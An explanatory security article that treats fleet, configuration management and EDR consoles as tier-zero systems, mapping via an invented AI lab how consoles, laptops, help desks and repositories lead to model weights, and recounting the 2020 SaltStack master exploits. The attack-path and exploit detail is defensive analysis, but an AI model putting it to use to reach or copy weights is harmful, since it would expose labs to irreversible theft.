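# Fleet management, configuration management and endpoint security consoles as tier-zero systems

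## Tier zero and the tools that run code on every machine

Organisations with many computers usually manage them with administrative tools that can make every machine carry out an instruction sent from one place, such as installing an update or erasing a disk. Whoever controls such a tool controls the machines, so many defenders class these tools as *tier zero*, the systems and accounts from which an attacker could take over an organisation's most important assets. Microsoft introduced the tiers in 2014 to protect Windows networks, and security teams have since applied the term much more widely. It is particularly relevant to companies that develop AI, because the numbers that make up a trained model are stored on computers that staff usually manage with such tools.

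### One order, thousands of machines

Cloudflare manages its worldwide network of servers with Salt, a configuration management program (software that brings many machines to a described state). *Finding the grain of sand in a heap of Salt* (2025), by Cloudflare engineers Onikute, Bezema and Rhodes, explains how this works. A central server, the master, publishes a job. Every managed machine runs a small program, the minion, which keeps a connection open to the master and listens for jobs. When a job matches the machine, the minion runs it and sends back the result. At its peak, Cloudflare makes hundreds of changes in 15 minutes on thousands of servers this way.

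No step in that sequence depends on why someone gave the command. The minion cannot distinguish a security fix from sabotage, and building one that could would be hard because deleting files and stopping services are ordinary administrative work.

Attackers noticed this long ago. *Software Deployment Tools* (2017), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, covers both running code on every connected system and wiping every hard drive. It describes how the hacking group APT32 sent out malware as a deployment task through a McAfee security console, and how the Medusa group has spread its encryption program with the commercial tools BigFix and PDQ Deploy. After an attack on the medical technology firm Stryker, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) also warned of activity that "misuses legitimate endpoint management software". Because a malicious deployment order can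 look normal, MITRE's detection advice focuses largely on circumstances, such as a deployment outside the maintenance window or from an unusual console.

A *host* is any computer under management, such as a laptop, a server or a machine with AI chips. A *fleet* is all the hosts that one organisation manages. An *agent* is a program on a host that reports to a central server and runs the commands it receives, such as Salt's minion. An *AI agent*, by contrast, is an AI system that acts. The *console* is the central server or web service from which administrators send commands, such as Salt's master. *Root* is the account with unlimited rights on a host, and its nearest equivalent on Windows is SYSTEM.

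Agents usually run as root because installing software and changing system settings require it. A person at the console can therefore have root powers across the fleet without knowing any host's password. In an example MITRE gives from Microsoft's products, people with certain cloud administrator roles can run scripts as SYSTEM on computers in the organisation's own offices. Some tools don't use an agent. Ansible, for example, logs in to each host over the network, which moves the power from the agent to the login credentials but changes little else.

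The tools fall into four families, though some products straddle two of them.

| Family | What it is for | What it can do to a host | Who usually operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management (Ansible, Salt, Puppet) | Bringing many hosts to a described state and keeping them there | Run commands as root; install, change or remove software and files | Infrastructure engineers |
| Remote monitoring platforms, often called RMM (Kaseya VSA) | Watching and repairing hosts from a distance | Run scripts with full rights, install software, open a remote session | IT support staff, or a managed service provider (a contractor that runs the IT of many clients) |
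| Device management (Microsoft Intune) | Enrolling and configuring laptops and phones | Change settings, install applications, run scripts on computers, erase the device | The IT team responsible for staff devices |
| Endpoint detection and response, or EDR (CrowdStrike Falcon) | Recording activity on hosts so that analysts can spot intrusions and intervene | Stop programs, cut the host off from the network, open a remote command session (*live response*) | Security analysts |

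The last column matters because one server can run agents from several of these families at once. Several teams then have root access to that server, and one of them may work for another company.

### Where the tiers come from

Tier zero began as a defence against pass-the-hash attacks on Windows networks. Many organisations keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service, whose records sit on servers called domain controllers. Anyone with full rights over the domain controllers can create accounts and take over any computer in the domain. In a pass-the-hash attack, an intruder takes over an unimportant computer, captures the logon credentials an administrator has left there, and uses them to log in to a more important one. An intruder who repeats this a few times can reach a domain controller. According to the Active Directory security company Semperis, Microsoft published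 its first paper on the problem in 2012 and introduced the tiers in the second version two years later.

*Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2* (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014) divides administrative power into three levels. Tier 0 is direct or indirect control of the domain controllers, the domains, or the forest (the outermost container of an organisation's accounts and computers). Tier 1 is control of servers, and tier 2 is control of workstations and other devices. Every account, computer and application belongs to exactly one tier. A person who works at two tiers gets two accounts with different passwords.

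The central rule is that a lower tier must never control a higher one. A second rule forbids accounts that control a higher tier from logging on to lower-tier computers, because logging on may expose their credentials to whoever controls the computer. A domain administrator who logs on to an infected laptop, for example, may give the intruder control of the whole domain, which would defeat the central rule. Jungles and colleagues adapted the scheme from two older formal models of computer security, Bell-LaPadula, which stops secrets from reaching people without clearance, and Biba, which stops less trusted sources from altering more trusted data. The tier model applies a similar one-way restriction to control, which may pass only from higher tiers to lower ones.

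The 2014 paper already treated management tools as part of the problem. It says an account must not reach a higher tier through "application agents", among other means. Where Configuration Manager, Microsoft's software deployment product, runs on domain controllers, the paper describes its administrators as "effectively domain administrators". The same is true of people who run the hypervisor (the software that hosts virtual machines) underneath a domain controller.

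The meaning of "indirect" control is less clear. In *What is Tier Zero*, a post written with Jonas Bülow Knudsen for the security firm SpecterOps, Shamir and Kohler (2023) complained that Microsoft's wording starts with "direct control" and then changes to "direct or indirect". They treat control as transitive, so if A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. Their example is EDR. Most EDR agents let analysts run commands on a host, and some, they write, "could make great C2 implants", the malware intruders use to operate a compromised machine. If such an agent runs on a domain controller, everyone who can control the EDR system can also control the domain controller.

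Shamir and Kohler define tier zero as the assets that control an organisation's identities, together with everything that the security of those assets depends on. The second part is deliberately broad. It includes a password even where login also requires a physical key and an attacker could not log in with the password alone.

Microsoft has since retired the tier model except in isolated Active Directory environments. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* replaces it with three planes. The control plane replaces tier 0 and governs who may access what. Tier 1 splits into a management plane, for IT management across the organisation, and a data and workload plane, which holds the applications, data and intellectual property that the other two planes serve. Tier 2 becomes access pathways for users and programs, and a newer version of the model, Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture*,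 adds AI agents. As in the tier model, nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one.

Most of the tools in the table seem to sit one step below the top of this diagram, and practitioners dispute whether all of them belong in tier zero. But Microsoft also accepts that an attacker who controls either of the upper planes can often take over the workloads indirectly. If the attacker's target is a workload, the difference between the two upper planes matters less than the diagram suggests.

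Microsoft's clean source principle is a more basic idea that settles most cases without a diagram. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* describes anything in control of an object as a "security dependency" of that object, which must be at least as trustworthy as the object itself. A system is therefore at least as sensitive as anything it can control.

A console that manages ten thousand office laptops and one server holding a company's most valuable data is as sensitive as that server. The same is true of the computer from which the administrator logs in to the console, and of the service that checks the login. Microsoft concedes that this gets complicated quickly, since most organisations have many thousands of control relationships, some of which are circular. Microsoft's *Security Control v3* tells customers to restrict the accounts that run security and management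 tools with agents on critical systems, because attackers who take over these tools "can immediately weaponize them".

### Four routes to a console

An attacker who wants to give orders to a fleet has four main ways of getting into that position.

1. A flaw in the server. The console is itself a piece of software, and hosts have to be able to reach it, sometimes from anywhere on the internet. A bad enough flaw lets a stranger give orders without logging in. MITRE recommends regular patching, which can't help against a zero-day, a flaw that is public or under attack before a fix exists.
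2. A stolen administrator login. Here the attacker uses the console exactly as its designers intended, and there is nothing to patch. What matters is how many people can log in, how the console checks who they are, and how much each of them may do.
3. The vendor's update channel. Agents and consoles take updates from the company that makes them, often automatically, and install them with full rights. Someone who controls that channel can reach every customer at once, including customers whose own logins and servers are in perfect order. An honest mistake at the vendor travels the same way.
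4. An upstream input. Many consoles get their orders from somewhere else, such as a code repository, or run extensions that other people wrote.

Cloudflare's system shows how the last of these works in normal use. Engineers merge changes into a repository. At set intervals the pipeline bundles the merged changes into a package, which the Salt masters fetch and install before they begin applying the new configuration to their hosts. So a person who can get a change merged can alter the fleet without access to a master. Changes must pass tests, and Cloudflare releases each version in stages. Onikute and colleagues designed their tools for accidents, but a malicious change would

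 follow the same path from commit to fleet.

### What an AI lab stands to lose

For an AI lab, the asset at the end of these chains is often its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), singles them out because they embody all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs, along with the developer's restrictions and monitoring. According to RAND, running the stolen model takes only computing power, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training, and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

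The theft of model weights cannot be undone. A lab can change a stolen password so that the stolen copy stops working, but it has no similar way to disable stolen weights. Even if the lab trains a better model, the thief can keep using the old one.

It is hard to say how often model weights have leaked or been stolen. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports of leaks from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. That is only limited reassurance because, as the trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out, a capable intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file untouched, so the owner may never find out.

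An attacker who wants to cripple an organisation through a console sends the erase order to as many hosts as possible. Everybody notices within the hour, and the organisation recovers, however painfully, by restoring backups and replacing machines. A thief, by contrast, needs only one host that can read the weights and has every reason to leave the rest alone.

Some safeguards therefore help much more against destructive changes than against changes that quietly read files. Cloudflare releases each new version to more machines only after those already running it have stayed healthy for a while. A staged release like this could stop a destructive change after the first batch of hosts, as long as the attacker can't bypass it. It would do little to stop a change that quietly reads a file, because every host would still look healthy.

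Unlike the wrecker, the thief has to get the data out, and frontier models run to terabytes. RAND thought this size made theft easier to monitor or prevent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a defensive study from 2025, also counts the size of the weights as an advantage to the defender, along with the predictability of a model server's normal behavior. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression reduces the obstacle. Both papers assume that the attacker already controls the server on which the model runs. A console with root on that server can give an attacker that control, and if it is the EDR console, the attacker also controls one of the tools that should detect the theft.

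The risk from these consoles therefore depends heavily on where the weights are stored. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected labs to confine them increasingly to data centres. That would put the weights out of some consoles' direct reach, but it would do less to protect a lab's other secrets. In a follow-up to its work on weights, RAND found that algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A console that manages only office laptops may still reach much of this information, even if it has no access to servers that hold weights.

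## Working out which systems can reach the model weights

A console can give an attacker access to a server that the console does not manage. Suppose an administrator logs in to a server from a laptop, and the device management console can run scripts on that laptop. Whoever controls the console can take over the laptop and, through it, the administrator's access to the server. A list of which tools run on which machines would not show this path. Defenders therefore draw a *control graph*, in which an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can take control of B.

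### Drawing the map and searching it

In *Chemins de contrôle en environnement Active Directory* (2014), Bouillot and Gras described how they drew such maps of Windows networks at ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Security reviews at the time mostly looked at directory permissions and administrator group membership. Bouillot and Gras added other kinds of control, such as policy files that run scripts on computers and records of which accounts log on where. They then joined the single steps into paths, which were much longer and less obvious than the ones reviewers usually found.

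BloodHound, a free program that draws these graphs and finds the shortest path to a target, followed in 2016. As Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler point out, the shortest path is useful to penetration testers, who break into networks at the owner's request, but it does not show the full extent of the problem. Defenders have to know about every path an intruder could use.

Finding them all is easy once the map exists. Call the asset W. Tier zero for W is W itself plus every system from which a path of arrows leads to W, however long the path. The search runs backwards:

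1. Start a list that contains only W.
2. Pick a system on the list and add every system that has an arrow pointing to it.
3. Do the same for each system on the list, including the new ones, until nothing new turns up.

The search examines each system only once, so it doesn't loop forever when systems control each other in a circle. A computer can quickly search even a map with millions of arrows.

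Deciding which arrows to draw is much harder. SpecterOps' *Getting Started with BHE* (2025) defines control broadly, as any relationship that can contribute to compromising an asset or affect whether it works. Someone worried about theft can ignore the second half of that definition, since breaking the storage system doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights. Knudsen and colleagues argue that anything an object's security depends on has "implicit control" of the object, even if no permission grants it. In this sense, a laptop controls the account of whoever is logged in to it, because it holds that person's credentials.

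The last arrow, into the model weights W, also needs a looser test than usual, because a thief only has to read them. A lab should draw an arrow to W from anything that can read W, including the backup system, which is easy to forget. In Windows networks, Knudsen and colleagues put the Backup Operators group in tier zero partly because its members can read every file on a domain controller, regardless of permissions. SpecterOps' *Tier Zero Classification*, a guide for organisations that keep their code on GitHub, leaves read-only access to every repository out of tier zero because it allows data theft but no changes, which is reasonable if the concern is who can take over the organisation.

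### An invented lab

A hypothetical AI lab has nine systems. The weights are in storage (W). Cluster hosts (G), servers with AI chips, load the weights to run the model. A configuration server (C) manages the cluster hosts and takes its instructions from a code repository (R). The lab also has an EDR console (E), a device management console (D), its administrators' laptops (L), a help desk (H) and an identity provider (P), the service that checks logins and grants access to other systems. Twelve arrows connect them.

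| Arrows | Reason |
|---|---|
| G→W | Cluster hosts load the weights, so root on a cluster host can read them |
| C→G | The configuration server runs commands as root on the cluster hosts |
| E→G, E→L | EDR agents run on the cluster hosts and on the administrators' laptops |
| D→L | Device management can run scripts on the laptops |
| R→C | The configuration server applies whatever engineers merge into the repository |
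| L→C, L→P | Administrators log in to the configuration server and the identity provider from their laptops |
| P→C, P→E, P→D | The identity provider decides who can log in to each of these systems |
| H→P | Help-desk staff can reset the logins of identity administrators |

The search starts at W and finds G. Arrows point to G from C and E, so both join the list. C adds the repository, the laptops and the identity provider. The laptops add device management, and the identity provider adds the help desk. All nine systems are now on the list.

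The lab is invented, but its arrows are ordinary, including those that lead from device management through a laptop to the identity provider. According to SpecterOps' *Intune Attack Paths* (2025), the Intune permission to create device configurations is enough to run code on managed devices. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, warns that a permission of this kind also gives its holder control over the identities associated with those devices. In a security assessment, Mandiant's testers followed such a path and gained the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID.

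Six groups of people control one of the lab's systems as part of their jobs.

| Group | People | Shortest path to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration administrators | 6 | C→G→W |
| EDR analysts | 30 | E→G→W |
| Identity administrators | 5 | P→C→G→W |
| Engineers who can merge into the repository | 40 | R→C→G→W |
| Device managers | 15 | D→L→C→G→W |
| Help-desk staff | 20 | H→P→C→G→W |

In total, 116 people can reach the weights. A manager asked to name them would probably think of the six configuration administrators and perhaps the EDR analysts, but would not expect the help desk to be included.

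Suppose the lab decides that 30 analysts with root on the cluster hosts are too many, and removes the EDR agents from those hosts. This deletes the arrow E→G, but the list of systems and people that can reach the weights stays the same, at nine systems and 116 people. The analysts still control the administrators' laptops, and the laptops control the configuration server. The analysts' shortest path to the weights has grown from two arrows to four (E→L→C→G→W), which may slow an intruder down and give the lab more chances to notice. But the lab also loses a good deal of visibility into its most valuable machines.

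The same is true of most single changes. For seven of the twelve arrows, deleting that arrow alone leaves the list unchanged. This is because the EDR console, device management, the laptops and the identity provider all control one another, directly or in a few steps, so an attacker who loses one route usually has another. A lab that fixes arrows one at a time, and measures success by the number fixed, could work for months without removing anyone from the list.

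### What 116 people add up to

Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of falling to an attacker, who might steal their login or infect their computer. The figure is invented, like the lab. The chance that a given person gets through the year safely is then 99%. If the cases are independent, the chance that all *n* people do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. With *p* for the yearly chance per person, the chance that at least one of them falls is

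1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 116 this comes to 69%. For the six configuration administrators alone it is 6%.

The 69% is only the chance that an attacker gets a starting point. The attacker still has to find the path to the weights and follow it without anyone stopping them. But the formula counts only people, so it leaves out flaws in the consoles themselves, attacks through a vendor's updates, and access that doesn't belong to a person. In *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About*, Perez (2026), who works at the security firm TrustedSec, warns of automated accounts with full control of Intune that somebody set up for a report or a trial project and then forgot.

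The most doubtful assumption is that staff accounts are compromised independently. The lab's staff use the same login page, run the same software and receive the same phishing emails, so their accounts tend to be compromised together. Suppose nobody is compromised in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a good phishing campaign has a 10% chance of catching each person. Each person's yearly risk is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 116 is compromised in a given year drops from 69% to 10%. In the bad year, the attacker can expect to get about a dozen accounts at once.

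Assuming independent risks therefore overstates the chance that at least one engineer is compromised. It also overstates how much safeguards that rely on two people help. Suppose every merge into the repository needs a second engineer's approval, so that an attacker must control two of the 40 engineers. With independent risks, this cuts the yearly chance of a successful takeover of the repository from 33% to 6%. In the phishing example, it cuts the chance only from 10% to 9%, because a campaign that catches one engineer will usually catch another. The second approval is still useful, for instance against a single malicious employee, but it adds less protection than the first calculation suggests unless the approver logs in differently or works from a different kind of machine.

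None of these percentages should go into a risk register. The formula is mainly useful for showing that the number of people matters about as much as how careful each one is. If better logins cut each person's risk by a factor of ten, the 69% would fall to 11%. Cutting the list from 116 people to 12 would have about the same effect.

### Do the consoles belong in tier zero?

This map puts every console in tier zero, but Microsoft's current model would put most of them one level lower, in the management plane that came from the old tier 1. In *Defending Tier 0*, the security architect Naunheim applies the model by placing the staff who operate Intune and Microsoft's EDR product day to day in tier 1, with roles that cover only certain groups of devices. There is a good practical reason for this, since tier-zero staff need separate accounts and locked-down computers, and a person who installs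 printers on office laptops shouldn't need either.

SpecterOps identifies tier-zero systems in two phases, starting from a list its software generates. The software marks the obvious members, such as the domain controllers and the top administrator roles, along with anyone who belongs to those groups. In phase one, the organisation adds systems that are almost always tier zero, including the servers that issue digital certificates and the vaults that hold administrators' passwords. In phase two, it adds systems that can run code on anything already in tier zero, such as Configuration Manager where it manages domain controllers. Jungles and colleagues had already singled out that case in 2014.

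SpecterOps leaves these tools to the second phase because attacking through them takes more sophistication and there are often many of them. The first reason now looks weaker, since Perez describes attackers who take over an administrator's account and then use the management platform's normal functions, which takes no special skill once they are in. An AI lab whose cluster hosts depend on a configuration server would do better to start with phase two.

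The University of Texas at Austin's *Permission Tier Model* already lists Configuration Manager in tier 0, beside the domain administrators, a backup product and the gateway for remote desktop sessions, and puts the help desk in tier 2. It also treats all tier 0 assets as equally sensitive, because they are "all effectively in control of each other". Knudsen and colleagues reject that as a general rule. The invented lab supports their view, because its configuration server has no path back to the identity provider. That server does control the cluster hosts and the weights, so it is enough for an attacker who only wants the weights.

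Writers on Intune go further, for somewhat different reasons. Perez argues that the Intune administrator role is "functionally equivalent to a Domain Admin" because an administrator can remove security software or erase the whole fleet. Perez would treat the administrators of Jamf (device management for Apple products), virtual machine platforms, software build pipelines and backups the same way. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* bases its argument on Intune's link with logins. Entra ID decides who can administer Intune, but Intune reports whether each device meets the organisation's rules, and Entra ID can refuse access based on that report. Someone who controls Intune can therefore mark compliant devices as non-compliant and lock their users out.

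Both arguments are convincing about sabotage but apply less to theft. A console that can erase ten thousand office laptops is a grave danger to the company, but it doesn't endanger the weights if no path leads to them from those laptops. Whether a system is tier zero depends on what is being protected, so a lab needs at least two lists of tier-zero systems, one for keeping the company running and one for keeping the weights secret.

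Microsoft and SpecterOps agree more than their diagrams suggest once the asset to be protected is fixed. Microsoft's list of roles that need its highest level of protection, which Knudsen and colleagues reproduce, includes the administrators of any management or security tool with agents on identity systems. A newer Microsoft benchmark keeps the earlier advice to restrict accounts in tools that administer critical systems. SpecterOps puts Configuration Manager in tier zero because of what it manages. Dark Reading's *How to Define Tier-Zero Assets in Active Directory Security* likewise treats some assets as tier zero everywhere, while the status of the rest depends on the organisation.

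The remaining disagreement is whether to treat a console as tier zero until someone shows that it manages nothing important, or to leave it out until someone shows that it does manage something important. The invented lab suggests the first default is better. Its device management console looks harmless because it manages only laptops, but a path of four arrows leads from it to the weights.

The answer can also differ between two people who use the same console. In *Tier Breakers*, a talk at the 2026 Troopers security conference, Naunheim and Christensen give the example of Intune's built-in help-desk role, which belongs in tier 2 when it is assigned for ordinary staff devices but in tier 0 when it is assigned for the computers of top administrators. A careful map would therefore have one point for each role and the devices it covers, instead of one for each product. If only three of the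 invented lab's 15 device managers could manage administrators' laptops, the other 12 would come off the list.

Naunheim and Christensen also show how such a division can fail. Some Intune permissions cannot be limited to a group of devices. If devices are grouped by label, someone who can edit the labels may be able to move a protected device into their own group. Naunheim and Christensen regard a separate *tenant* (a customer's own instance of a cloud service, with its own administrators) as a much stronger boundary than roles within a shared tenant.

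### If everything is tier zero

One objection is that this definition is too broad. It put all nine of the lab's systems on the list, and a label that applies to every system can't help anyone decide what to protect first. Treating 116 people as top administrators would also be expensive and unpopular. Perez meets resistance to the idea even from customers whose machines attackers have already encrypted.

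The invented lab contains only systems that matter to the example. A real company also has a payroll system, a public website, meeting-room screens and many laptops whose users administer nothing. The identity provider has arrows to most of these, but a system belongs on the list only if an arrow leads from it towards the weights.

This answer is incomplete, because in a badly separated company the list can cover most of the network. Narrowing the definition of tier zero would shorten the list, but for a lab's weights that would be a mistake. SpecterOps' guide for GitHub excludes individual repositories, "even critical ones", and reserves tier zero for control over the whole organisation. Under that definition, the list would omit the repository that feeds the configuration server, and with it the 40 engineers who are the largest group in the table.

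A better reply is to remove arrows. If the search puts the help desk in tier zero because its 20 workers can reset the logins of identity administrators, the lab can block those resets instead of protecting all 20 workers like top administrators. This deletes H→P and takes them off the list. Naunheim describes settings in Entra ID that do roughly this, by reserving changes to privileged accounts for a few designated administrators. BloodHound Enterprise, SpecterOps' commercial product, takes the same approach. It draws a boundary around the systems that the organisation accepts as tier zero, and reports any control over them from outside as an attack path to close. The full list from the backward search therefore describes the lab's current state, which the lab can change to match the boundary it chooses.

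This can work for the EDR console, but it takes more than one step. Deleting E→G alone achieved nothing. If the lab deletes E→L as well, the console has no path left and its 30 analysts drop out of the count. Together with the help desk change, this leaves 66 people and lowers the yearly chance that at least one person in the count is compromised from 69% to 48%. That is a modest gain for deleting three of the twelve arrows, and two of those deletions mean the lab can no longer open a remote session on its most sensitive machines during an attack.

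Some arrows have to stay, because the cluster hosts must read the weights to run the model and something must configure those hosts. The objection is therefore right that tier zero will always include more than the storage system. The remaining systems warrant the expensive protection, and there should be few enough of them for the lab to afford it.

The reply also depends on a complete map. The one above leaves out the engineers' laptops. In a real lab these would have an arrow to the repository, since engineers merge changes from them, and device management and EDR would probably control them too. Removing the administrators' laptops from the EDR console's control would then not be enough. Maps also go out of date. If someone reinstalls the EDR agent on a single administrator's laptop, all 30 analysts are back on the list. Knudsen and colleagues conclude from the history of Microsoft's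 tiers that such rules work only if an organisation can check that it is following them, which here means running the search again after every change.

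## Configuration management and the SaltStack attacks of 2020

In the invented lab, five of the six groups reach the weights through the configuration server, and the repository sits one step behind it. How much an attacker gains from either depends on how the tool works. Ansible, Salt and Puppet all turn a text file into a command that runs as root, but they store the authority to run it in different places. In May 2020 attackers took over Salt servers at several technology organisations in a single night, and the victims published unusually frank accounts of the attacks.

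### From a text file to a root command

An engineer might want every server in a fleet to run a program that keeps its clock accurate. With any of the three tools, the engineer writes a few lines in a file stating that the program should be installed and running, then merges the file into a repository. The tools differ in what happens after the merge.

In Ansible, such a file is called a playbook. Ansible runs from a control node, a computer that holds a list of the hosts and a private key for SSH, the standard way of logging in to Linux machines over a network. Every host keeps the matching public key and lets in anyone who can prove they have the private one. The control node logs in to each host, copies over a small program and runs it, usually with root rights. The program installs the clock software if it is missing and reports back, and Ansible then deletes it. The only part of Ansible's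 setup that needs to stay on the host between runs is the public key.

The private key is therefore more useful to an attacker than Ansible itself. Anyone who copies it can log in from any machine that can reach the hosts, without the control node or the playbooks, until an administrator removes the public key from every host.

Large organisations usually run playbooks from a controller, a web console available free as AWX or as part of Red Hat's commercial Ansible Automation Platform. The controller fetches playbooks from the repository and keeps SSH keys and cloud passwords in an encrypted database. Staff can start approved jobs without seeing the keys, which is safer than keeping copies on their laptops. But the controller has to decrypt a key to use it, so an attacker with root on the controller can decrypt it too. Some organisations keep the keys in a separate vault and let the controller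 fetch them for each job. The controller then needs a credential for the vault, which an attacker can steal instead.

Ansible also has a pull mode, in which each host runs a scheduled task that downloads the repository and applies the playbook to itself, so no central machine holds keys to the fleet. In the control graph, the configuration server disappears and an arrow runs directly from the repository to the hosts (R→G). Anyone who can merge a change, or who administers the service that stores the repository, therefore has root on every host after the next scheduled run.

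Salt's minions, including those at Cloudflare, wait for jobs from the master. A new minion creates a key pair and sends the public key to the master, where an administrator accepts it. The minion also stores the master's public key so it can recognise the master later. When the engineer orders the change, the master publishes a job, and each minion that matches it fetches the text file from the master, works out what is missing and installs it as root. The master can also publish a single command without a file.

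The master's private key proves to the minions that they are talking to the right server. A second secret, the *root key*, proves to the master that a command comes from its own root account. An attacker who has the private key must still get between the minions and the master, whereas one who has the root key only needs to be able to send the master a request.

Puppet agents request instructions from a server every half hour by default. Each agent sends facts about its host, such as the operating system. The server combines these with the engineer's files to compile a catalogue, a complete description of how that host should be configured. The agent compares the catalogue with the host, corrects any differences as root and sends a report. A certificate authority, usually on the Puppet server, signs the certificates that the server and agents use to authenticate each other. An attacker who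 stole the authority's private key could impersonate the server if they could also redirect the hosts' traffic. They could also impersonate a host and request its catalogue, which may contain passwords.

| Design | Gain from the main secret | Gain from the server | Gain from the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible with a controller | SSH key: a login on every host that accepts it, often with root rights | Every stored key, and the power to start any job | Root on the hosts when someone next runs the playbook |
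| Ansible in pull mode | Download credential: a copy of the playbooks, but no control | No central server except the one that stores the repository | Root on every host at its next scheduled run |
| Salt | Root key: orders to every minion, for anyone who can reach the master | Orders to every minion within seconds | Root when the master next applies the files |
| Puppet | Certificate authority's key: posing as the server or as a host | A special catalogue for any chosen host | Root on every host at its next check-in |

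The last column hardly varies. An attacker who gets a change merged needs no key, because the tool delivers the change using its own key. Every login and certificate check succeeds because the command comes from the right server. Usually more people can merge changes than can log in to the server (40 versus six in the invented lab), and the build programs that test and package changes often have similar rights. Many playbooks and Puppet files also pull in modules that outsiders wrote and published, so people with no connection to the organisation may also be able to affect its fleet.

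A change that an attacker merges into the repository normally stays in the history with a name, a time and the exact text, and a colleague may read it before it runs, especially where the organisation requires code review or signed changes. A command typed at a Salt master leaves much less evidence, so an intruder with a choice would probably prefer to attack the master. In May 2020 the intruders gained access to Salt masters directly.

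### Two flaws in the Salt master

SaltStack was the company behind Salt. In early 2020 a Salt user hired the Finnish security firm F-Secure to check the program, and F-Secure's consultants, led by Olle Segerdahl, found two serious flaws in the Salt master.

F-Secure's *SaltStack authorization bypass* explains that a master communicates through a publish server, which sends jobs to the minions, and a request server, which receives messages such as status reports and job results. The request server has to answer some messages from machines the master does not know yet, because a new minion must make contact before anyone can accept its key.

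The first flaw, CVE-2020-11651, was in the part of the master that handles requests from callers who have not logged in. It should have exposed only the few functions needed before login, but it also exposed internal ones. One of these put messages directly on the publish server, and minions would run them as jobs with root privileges. Another returned the root key. A caller who had never logged in could therefore send commands to every minion or act as the master's administrator.

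The second flaw, CVE-2020-11652, was a directory traversal. The master's functions for reading and writing files in particular directories did not check whether a requested path led outside those directories, so a caller could reach files anywhere on the master. Salt Project's *Salt 3000.2 Release Notes* describe this flaw as open to "authenticated users", but F-Secure found that unauthenticated users could also reach one of the affected functions, and the first flaw gave them the root key anyway.

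Both flaws received 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, but the fixes were simple. Sarda and Sahu report in *Coinminers Exploit SaltStack Vulnerabilities CVE-2020-11651 and CVE-2020-11652* that SaltStack added an explicit list of the functions that unauthenticated users may call and a check that a path stays inside its directory.

The attackers' commands came from the genuine master, so they passed the minions' checks without anyone having to break Salt's encryption or forge a key. A control graph drawn in April 2020 would have shown arrows to the master from its administrators, their laptops and the repository. The flaw added an arrow from every machine that could connect to the request server, which for some masters included any machine on the internet.

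### Four days in spring

F-Secure reported the flaws on 16 March. SaltStack confirmed them on 24 March, warned users on 23 April that a fix was coming, and released it on 29 April. F-Secure published its advisory the next day. It withheld its attack code because it expected "any competent hacker" to write their own within 24 hours.

F-Secure had also scanned the internet and counted more than 6,000 masters that anyone could connect to. Segerdahl had expected far fewer, since there are few good reasons to expose such a system. *New vulnerabilities make exposed Salt hosts easy targets* (Pilkey, 2020) quotes his advice to the masters' owners: "Patch by Friday or compromised by Monday". That Friday was 1 May, a public holiday in much of Europe.

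The attacks began on Saturday evening in America, early on Sunday 3 May in Europe. Three unrelated organisations noticed trouble within 18 minutes. The search company Algolia got its first alarm at 01:12 UTC, the software maker Xen Orchestra lost services at 01:18, and the blogging platform Ghost had servers under strain at 01:30. Tenable's *CVE-2020-11651, CVE-2020-11652* (2020) reports that a researcher's decoy servers in three parts of the world drew the same attack, which suggests that a program was working through the whole internet.

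TechTarget's *Critical SaltStack vulnerabilities exploited in several data breaches* notes that the fix came out before the attacks, so the vulnerabilities were not zero-days. However, Xen Orchestra's *SaltStack CVE-2020-11651 and CVE-2020-11652 incident* says that automatic updates would not have helped the company, because its Linux distribution had not yet supplied the fixed version.

Other users never saw the warning. Ghost found that SaltStack's message in its chat community of about 6,000 people drew six responses, and that fewer than 200 people viewed its email to a mailing list that the documentation did not mention. Ghost said F-Secure had also given SaltStack the addresses of the 6,000 exposed masters and suggested notifying users in phases, but that SaltStack did not notify them that way. Ghost still blamed itself for having no process for following such notices.

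There was more disagreement over whether the victims should have exposed their masters at all. SaltStack said in its notice, which the Salt Project still lists on its *Security* page, that users who had followed "fundamental internet security guidelines" were not affected. Ghost replied that SaltStack advertised secure communication based on keys and that the product's instructions explicitly called for open ports. F-Secure thought that Salt's own access controls were not robust enough for hostile networks, and that a master should accept connections only from known minions.

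F-Secure's advice would have stopped this attack. Algolia adopted it afterwards, so it was evidently practical for a company with thousands of servers. But a filter that admits known minions would not have stopped an intruder who already controlled one of them from using the flaw to take over the master and then all the rest. *Hackers Exploiting SaltStack Vulnerability Hit Data Centers* (Korolov, 2020) quotes Segerdahl making much the same point about customers' servers in shared data centres. An intruder could have reached an important host through an unimportant one under the same master.

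### LineageOS, Ghost and DigiCert

LineageOS, a free version of Android, had more than 1.4 million downloads at the time. Its maintainers announced that an attacker had used the flaw in their Salt master to enter their main infrastructure at around 8 p.m. Pacific time on 2 May. The worst outcome would have been the theft of its signing keys, which an attacker could have used to make a malicious system update that phones would accept as genuine.

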